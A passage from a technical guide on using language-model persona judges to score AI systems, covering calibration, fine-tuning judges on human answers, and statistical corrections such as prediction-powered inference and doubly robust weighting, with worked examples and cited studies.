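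For individual predictions, the judge should give a probability based on everything in that person's record. The evaluator can ask the judge to state this probability or read it from the probabilities the judge assigns to the answer letters, and should check both methods against real choices. A single verdict is enough when the evaluator wants only the best guess for each person.

### Fine-tuning on human answers

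Base models spread their probabilities more widely than instruction-tuned ones, but they are usually less accurate judges. Training a model further on people's answers might improve both spread and accuracy, but whether the improvement holds depends on what in the test differs from the training data.

| What the researchers trained on | What was new in the test | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Ratings with each rater's ID (Orlikowski and colleagues) | The texts | Clearly better than using the text alone |
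| Ratings with IDs or demographics (Orlikowski and colleagues) | The raters | Almost no better than using the text alone |
| Ratings with each rater's past ratings or value profile (Sorensen and colleagues) | The raters | Better than with no information about the rater, and well calibrated |
| Users' choices, with no personalisation (Ryan and colleagues) | The choices | 71.5% accuracy on Chatbot Arena and 63.5% on PRISM |

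Fine-tuning with IDs also improved the match with groups of raters. On texts that raters disagreed about, Orlikowski and colleagues' models came closest to the real distribution of ratings when they had IDs, although ratings of these texts were still harder to predict than ratings of the others.

Sorensen and colleagues' calibration result is promising because a calibrated judge's probabilities have the right spread by definition. The researchers trained for only one pass through the data, since longer training can damage calibration. But they split the data by rater, not by question. On OpinionQA, for example, the model trained on some people's answers to 77 questions and then predicted other people's answers to the same 77. A persona judge has to evaluate responses that nobody has rated yet, and the result doesn't show that the model would stay calibrated on those.

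According to Taday Morocho and colleagues, Cao and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned models on country-level survey results and got closer to the real distributions of answers, even for questions and countries outside the training data. This is some evidence that fine-tuning helps estimate how a group's views are split, but it doesn't show which members hold which view.

The last row of the table shows that a fine-tuned model with no information about individual users beat every prompted 70B judge in Ryan and colleagues' comparison by at least 5 points. Adding personas and past choices to the fine-tuned model changed its accuracy by less than the margin of error. The model had learned what these users tend to like from thousands of choices, which is more data than many evaluators will have. Evaluators with that much data should fine-tune first and then test whether adding a persona improves accuracy.

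### Why added randomness doesn't improve predictions

Raising the temperature can correct overconfident probabilities, but sampling answers from the corrected probabilities makes individual predictions worse. Suppose 60% of a group prefers response A and the judge gives A a probability of 0.9 for every member. A temperature of about 5.4 lowers that probability to 0.6.

| | Probability of 0.9 | Probability of 0.6 |
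|---|---|---|
| Squared error of the probability | 0.33 | 0.24 |
| Choices matched by the likeliest answer | 60% | 60% |
| Choices matched by a sampled answer | 58% | 52% |

The new probability is better calibrated, and the sampled answers now have the right split, but the judge is no better at predicting who prefers A.

Adding random noise to predicted ratings also makes them less accurate. If the noise is unrelated to people's answers, the expected squared error rises by the variance of the noise. If the digital twins' averages were right, adding enough noise to bring their spread from 63% to 100% of the spread in people's answers would lower their correlation with people from 0.20 to 0.13 and raise the squared error from 1.14 to 1.75 times the variance of people's answers.

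Other ways of adding variety, such as inventing biographies or raising the temperature of the model that writes the personas, deserve the same suspicion. They can make predictions differ more, but only evidence about the person can make those differences correct.

### A procedure for choosing a setup

1. **Decide what the score is about.** For a group's overall split, ask the judge for a stated distribution and leave out individual personas. To compare systems that adapt to individuals, give the judge the same evidence about each user that the systems have.
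2. **Start without a persona.** Collect choices from real users, set some of those users aside for testing, and measure the judge's squared error on them.
3. **Add evidence about the person.** Try past choices first, then facts that correlate with similar choices, and demographic labels last. Keep an addition only if it lowers the error for the test users and works better than the same kind of evidence from somebody else.
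4. **Adjust the probabilities.** Use the other users' choices to pick a temperature, then check calibration on the test users. Sample answers only to simulate a population.
5. **Repeat with another wording.** Treat the ranking of two systems as unsettled if it changes.

These tests need a fair amount of data. Suppose adding a persona changes the judge's verdict on 20% of pairs, correcting it on 12% and making it wrong on 8%, for a net gain of 4 percentage points. With 500 independent choices, the 95% confidence interval for the gain runs from about 0 to 8 points. If each user contributes several choices, the evaluator will need more choices to get the same precision.

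The evaluator should drop the persona if it brings no measurable gain, or if people agree so widely that the judge's default answer is already accurate. If the persona helps on average but increases the error for one group, the evaluator can drop it for that group, as long as the scores can still be compared fairly between groups.

Even without a persona, a judge matches some groups better than others. Every model that Occhipinti and colleagues tested without one matched college-educated annotators best. The base models' similarity scores were 0.089 higher for White annotators than for Black annotators, equivalent to moving more than a third of the probability by one point on a five-point scale. The gap was 0.047 for instruction-tuned models. Uneven numbers of raters explain part of this, but an evaluator who removes the persona still has to check the judge's errors group by group.

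## Correcting the scores with ratings from real people

A better prompt reduces a judge's errors, but the evaluator still doesn't know how large the remaining ones are. The evaluator can ask a random sample of users to rate the responses written for them, compare these ratings with the judge's predictions to estimate its average error, and subtract that error from the score.

### The basic correction

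corrected score = judge's average over all cases + average of (user's rating − judge's rating) over the rated cases

Suppose the judge rates 10,000 cases and predicts that 80% of the users would be satisfied. The evaluator picks 200 of the cases at random and asks the users themselves. In those 200 cases, the judge predicted that 78% of the users would be satisfied, but 58% were, so the judge's estimate was 20 points too high. The corrected score is 0.80 + (0.58 − 0.78) = 0.60.

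Statisticians call this prediction-powered inference. *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (2026) proves that the estimate is right on average for any sample sizes. This holds whatever the source of the judge's bias, so the evaluator doesn't need to know whether it is caricature, flattening or a preference for long answers. But the rated cases must be a random sample of the cases the score covers.

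Dorner, Nastl and Hardt (2024), in *Limits to scalable evaluation at the frontier*, give the variance of the estimate. Its square root is the standard error:

standard error = √(Var(judge) / N + Var(user − judge) / n)

n is the number of cases that both the users and the judge rated, and N is the number that only the judge rated. For yes-or-no ratings, Var(user − judge) is the share of cases where the two disagree, minus the square of their average difference. Suppose 50 of the 200 users were dissatisfied when the judge predicted satisfaction, and 10 were satisfied when it predicted dissatisfaction. They disagree in 30% of cases, so the variance is 0.30 − 0.20² = 0.26. The standard error is √(0.17 / 9,800 + 0.26 / 200), or 3.6 percentage points, and the 95% confidence interval runs from 53% to 67%.

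The 200 users' ratings alone would have given 58% with a standard error of 3.5 points, so the judge made the estimate slightly less precise. The evaluator can avoid this by giving the judge a weight, λ:

corrected score = users' average + λ × (judge's average over all cases − judge's average over the rated cases)

Setting λ to 1 gives the basic correction, and setting it to 0 ignores the judge. When the judge rates far more cases than people do, the best λ is Cov(user, judge) / Var(judge), which is the calibration slope. In the example, this is about 0.45, which gives a corrected score of 58.9% and reduces the standard error to 3.2 points. Matching that precision without a judge would take ratings from 233 users. If the judge rated another million cases, it would take 234, because nearly all the remaining error comes from having asked only 200 people.

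### When the raters differ from the users

The basic correction can fail if the people who give ratings are unlike the system's users. Guerdan and colleagues call this evaluation sampling bias. It can arise because the recruits or the content they rate differ from those in deployment, or because some recruits don't finish. In DICES, a dataset of safety ratings for chatbot conversations, about 46% of the raters belonged to Generation Z, compared with 25% in the census figures that the researchers used. Nineteen of the 123 raters were also excluded for failing attention checks.

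Their method starts with a model that predicts a person's rating from the person's recorded characteristics, the content and the persona rating. The persona rating is only one input, so the model can learn to discount it where it misleads. The method then corrects the predictions with the human ratings, giving more weight to kinds of cases that are common in deployment but rare among the ratings:

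weight = (frequency among users / frequency among recruits) / probability that the recruit finishes

corrected score = average prediction for users + average over recruits of weight × (rating − prediction)

Recruits who don't finish have a weight of zero. In this invented example, everyone finishes.

| | Over 45 | Under 45 |
|---|---|---|
| Share of users | 80% | 20% |
| Share of recruits | 20% | 80% |
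| Weight | 4 | 0.25 |
| Predicted satisfaction | 60% | 75% |
| Real satisfaction | 40% | 70% |

The true score is 0.8 × 40% + 0.2 × 70% = 46%, and the average prediction for users is 63%. Among the recruits, the predictions are 8 points too high on average, so an unweighted correction lowers the estimate to 55%. With the weights, the correction is 0.2 × 4 × 20 + 0.8 × 0.25 × 5 = 17 points, which lowers the estimate to the true score of 46%.

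If the predictions had been right for both age groups, the weights wouldn't have mattered because there would have been nothing to correct. The estimate is therefore right on average if either the predictions or the weights are right, a property called double robustness. If both are wrong, the bias is the average product of their errors, so improving either one helps. For example, rough weights of 3 and 0.5 give an estimate of 49%.

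The method relies on several assumptions:

- Recruits and users with the same recorded characteristics would rate the same content in the same way, on average and in spread.
- Among people with the same characteristics who see the same content, finishing the task is unrelated to the rating they would give.
- Every kind of recruit has some chance of finishing, and every kind of case found in deployment can also occur among the recruits.
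- The persona rating depends only on the recorded characteristics, the content and random noise.

The first assumption is the hardest to defend. People over 45 who do paid rating work online may be more comfortable with chatbots than a clinic's patients of the same age, and weighting the ratings by age can't correct for that difference.

For valid confidence intervals, the theorem also requires the ratings and weights to be bounded. The errors in both the predictions and the weights must shrink towards zero as the data grows, and their product must shrink faster than 1/√N, where N is the number of deployment cases. For instance, both errors could shrink slightly faster than 1/N^¼, or one could shrink slowly if the other shrank quickly. These conditions are stricter than the paper's summary that one good component is enough. The researchers also split the human ratings into five parts and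 corrected each part using models trained on the other four, so no rating influenced its own prediction.

They tested the method on simulated data and on two partly real datasets. The PRISM test used 1,000 real conversations, but GPT-5 generated the "human" ratings of helpfulness, from 1 to 100. In the DICES test, real people had rated 300 conversations for safety, from 1 to 4. They then varied the differences between recruits and users, the dropout rate and the quality of the persona ratings. The table shows averages across these conditions. Coverage is the share of 95% confidence intervals that contained the true score, so it should be 95%.

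| Method | PRISM: error | PRISM: coverage | DICES: error | DICES: coverage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average persona rating | 10.00 | 0% | 0.34 | 0% |
| Average human rating from recruits | 1.30 | 0% | 0.10 | 0% |
| Basic correction with a tuned λ | 1.03 | 0% | 0.06 | 1% |
| RePPI, a refined version of that correction | 0.63 | 66% | 0.04 | 40% |
| Doubly robust, weights from two separate models | 0.68 | 82% | 0.05 | 32% |
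| Doubly robust, weights learned directly | 0.46 | 93% | 0.02 | 86% |

The researchers made the persona ratings by adding a bias of a tenth of the scale to the "human" ones, so the persona average's 10-point error isn't evidence about language models. The recruits' own average was off by only 1.3 points out of 100, so the main benefit of the doubly robust method was a more reliable confidence interval. Even that interval contained the true value less than 95% of the time on DICES, the only test with real people's ratings.

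The last two rows differ in how they find the weights. One estimates the two frequencies and the finishing probability separately and then divides, which can magnify small errors, especially when the content is text. The better version trains a small neural network to output the weight directly.

Another DICES test used persona ratings from real models. GPT-5's ratings had a correlation of 0.43 with people's ratings, compared with 0.23 for GPT-4o mini's, and led to better coverage. With artificial persona ratings, the method needed a correlation of at least 0.65 for valid coverage on both datasets. About 25 people rated each DICES conversation, so the human ratings are mostly observers' opinions, not first-person ratings.

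### What flattening costs

A correction can remove the bias that flattening causes, but it can't supply the missing information about individuals. The number of human ratings that a judge saves depends on ρ, the correlation between its ratings and people's. Arawjo (2026), in *How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results*, gives the number of human ratings that would be equally precise without a judge:

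effective n = n / (1 − ρ² × (1 − n/N))

In this formula, N is the total number of cases that the judge rated. However large N is, the judge can't multiply the value of the human ratings by more than 1 / (1 − ρ²). Dorner and colleagues prove that, for yes-or-no ratings of randomly chosen cases, no unbiased method can beat this limit unless it uses details of the individual cases.

If a judge gives the same verdict to everyone in a group, its verdicts can explain only the variance between groups. In the 60/40 example, that is 4% of the total variance, so combining the verdicts with 200 human ratings gives an estimate at most as precise as one from 208 human ratings alone. The table shows this equivalent number of ratings for each kind of judge output, assuming the judge rates a very large number of cases.

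| Judge's output | With λ = 1 | With the best λ |
|---|---|---|
| Likeliest answer | 125 | 208 |
| Sampled answer | 104 | 200 |
| Probability | 208 | 208 |

With a weight of 1, using the most likely answers loses more than a third of the value of the human ratings. The best weight, 0.2, shrinks the exaggerated gap between the groups to its real size. Caricature that only exaggerates a real gap therefore doesn't reduce precision once the evaluator has tuned the weight, but tuning can't recover the variety lost within groups.

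The evaluator could get the same gain in precision, equivalent to eight extra ratings, without a judge by recruiting 100 of the 200 raters from each group. The mix of groups then can't vary by chance, which removes the same 4% of the variance. A judge saves more human ratings than this only if it can distinguish between members of a group or between cases.

Richer personas help only a little. With the 19% of variance that Suchecki and Florès's personas explained, 200 ratings combined with the model's scores would give about the same precision as 247 ratings alone. With the correlation of 0.20 that Peng and colleagues found for their digital twins, they would give the precision of 208. These figures describe differences between people who answer the same question. In a real evaluation the responses differ too, so a judge that recognises an obviously bad response somewhat reduces the number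 of ratings needed, even if it can't tell users apart.

Arawjo's simulations suggest aiming for a ρ² of at least 0.4, where the judge multiplied the value of the human ratings by about 1.6 on average. Arawjo considers a judge below 0.2 too poor to be worth using. Dorner and colleagues add a limit for yes-or-no scores. If the judge agrees with people no more often than the system succeeds, it can at most double the value of the human ratings. For example, if a system satisfies 70% of users and the judge predicts their satisfaction correctly 65% of the time, 200 human ratings combined with the judge's scores are worth no more than 400 human ratings alone.

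The agreement rate alone doesn't show how many human ratings a judge will save. Suppose 90% of users are satisfied and the judge predicts satisfaction for a random 90% of all users. It agrees with users 82% of the time and gets the overall satisfaction rate exactly right, but its predictions have zero correlation with users' ratings, so it saves none.

### What a correction leaves wrong

Correcting the overall score can still leave the group scores badly wrong. Suppose the judge predicts 90% satisfaction in one group and 70% in another of the same size, while the real figure is 60% in both. Subtracting the average error of 20 points gives the right overall score, 60%, but the group scores become 70% and 50%. The false 20-point gap between the groups remains. To remove it, the evaluator has to estimate the judge's error separately in each group.

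A separate correction for each group still doesn't show what any individual member wants. For example, it can show that 40% of a group prefer response B, but not which members do.

Correcting the average also doesn't make the judge safe to train on. Subtracting the same amount from every score doesn't change which reply scores highest, so a system trained on the corrected scores would learn to write the same replies as before. In the earlier example about assisted dying, ratings from Catholic users would show the judge's error about the religious reply, but training keeps producing new kinds of reply that nobody has rated.

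Landesberg and Narayan (2025), in *Causal Judge Evaluation*, show that a correction learned on one system can fail on another that writes differently. They used one system's answers to learn how to convert a judge's scores into better estimates of quality, then applied the conversion to four other systems. It worked for three ordinary variants but overrated a system designed to be unhelpful. The test used GPT-5's ratings in place of people's, and nobody trained a system on the corrected scores, so the result is only indirect evidence about training.

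### Collecting the ratings

The raters should be the system's users, each rating responses to a question they really asked. The evaluator should choose them at random within each group whose score will be reported. The evaluator should also record who declines or drops out, since the doubly robust weights depend on this. To compare two systems, the evaluator should have the same users rate both systems' responses, as Arawjo's corrections for paired comparisons require.

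The evaluator also needs a separate set of ratings to choose the judge's prompt and persona. Arawjo warns that even reviewing the disagreements and adjusting the prompt fits the judge to those cases, which makes its errors look smaller than they are. The evaluator can also use these separate ratings to get a first estimate of ρ². If ρ² is below 0.2, the evaluator should improve the judge or rely on the human ratings alone.

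Arawjo recommends at least 30 human ratings for each system or condition, and treats 15 as the absolute minimum. That is enough for the statistical method to behave properly, but not for a precise score. For a margin of error m, the number of ratings required is about:

n = (1.96 / m)² × Var(user) × (1 − ρ²)

The table gives the margins for yes-or-no ratings that split evenly, when the judge rates many more cases than people do.

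| Human ratings | Margin with ρ² = 0.04 | Margin with ρ² = 0.4 |
|---|---|---|
| 30 | ±18 points | ±14 points |
| 100 | ±10 points | ±8 points |
| 200 | ±7 points | ±5 points |
| 400 | ±5 points | ±4 points |

These margins apply to each score separately. If the judge is weak, an evaluator needs about 100 ratings per group to estimate every group's score to within 10 points, or about 500 ratings for five groups. Each rating should come from a different person.

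Sampling equally from groups of unequal size makes the overall score less precise. Suppose one group contains 90% of users and the other 10%, and 92 people from each rate the system. With a ρ² of 0.04, each group's score has a margin of about 10 points. The overall score, which weights each group by its share of users, has a margin of 9 points. If the 184 raters had matched the mix of users, that margin would have been 7 points, but only about 18 raters would have come from the smaller group.

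An evaluator who changes the judge, prompt or persona can usually keep the human ratings. Fiedler (2026), in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, notes that the new judge only has to rate the same cases again. This isn't enough if the evaluator used those cases to pick the new judge.

A new version of the graded system generally needs new human ratings, because the judge may make different mistakes about its responses. Reusing the old correction is tempting, and *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025) describes a method that can allow it. The method estimates how often the judge approves good responses and how often it approves bad ones, then works backwards from its overall approval rate:

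score = (judge's approval rate − approval rate for bad responses) / (approval rate for good responses − approval rate for bad responses)

The result holds for new data if the judge's verdict depends only on whether the response is actually good. A judge that caricatures groups doesn't meet this condition, because its mistakes also depend on who the user is.

Fiedler tested what happens when the judge's mistakes depend on which system it is judging. Two models, Gemma 3 12B and Qwen 2.5 7B, answered biology questions with known answers, and Gemma was 4.8 points more accurate. With Mistral Large as the judge, the uncorrected scores put Gemma 13 points behind. Applying one shared set of error rates to both models put it 33 points behind, with a confidence interval of 19 to 49. The formula divides by the difference between the two approval rates, which magnifies any mismatch when the judge is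 poor. Correcting each model with its own labels put Gemma 15 points ahead, which is the right order but too large a lead.

The judge's errors can also change when the users or their questions do. Landesberg and Narayan recommend collecting a small sample of new ratings for each user segment or time period and checking whether the old correction still works. But a small sample will catch only large changes. At the disagreement rate in the first example, the evaluator would need about 200 new ratings for an 80% chance of detecting a 10-point change in the judge's average error, even if the old correction were known exactly. Since 200 ratings were enough to estimate the original correction, an evaluator who collects that many should use them to calculate a new one.
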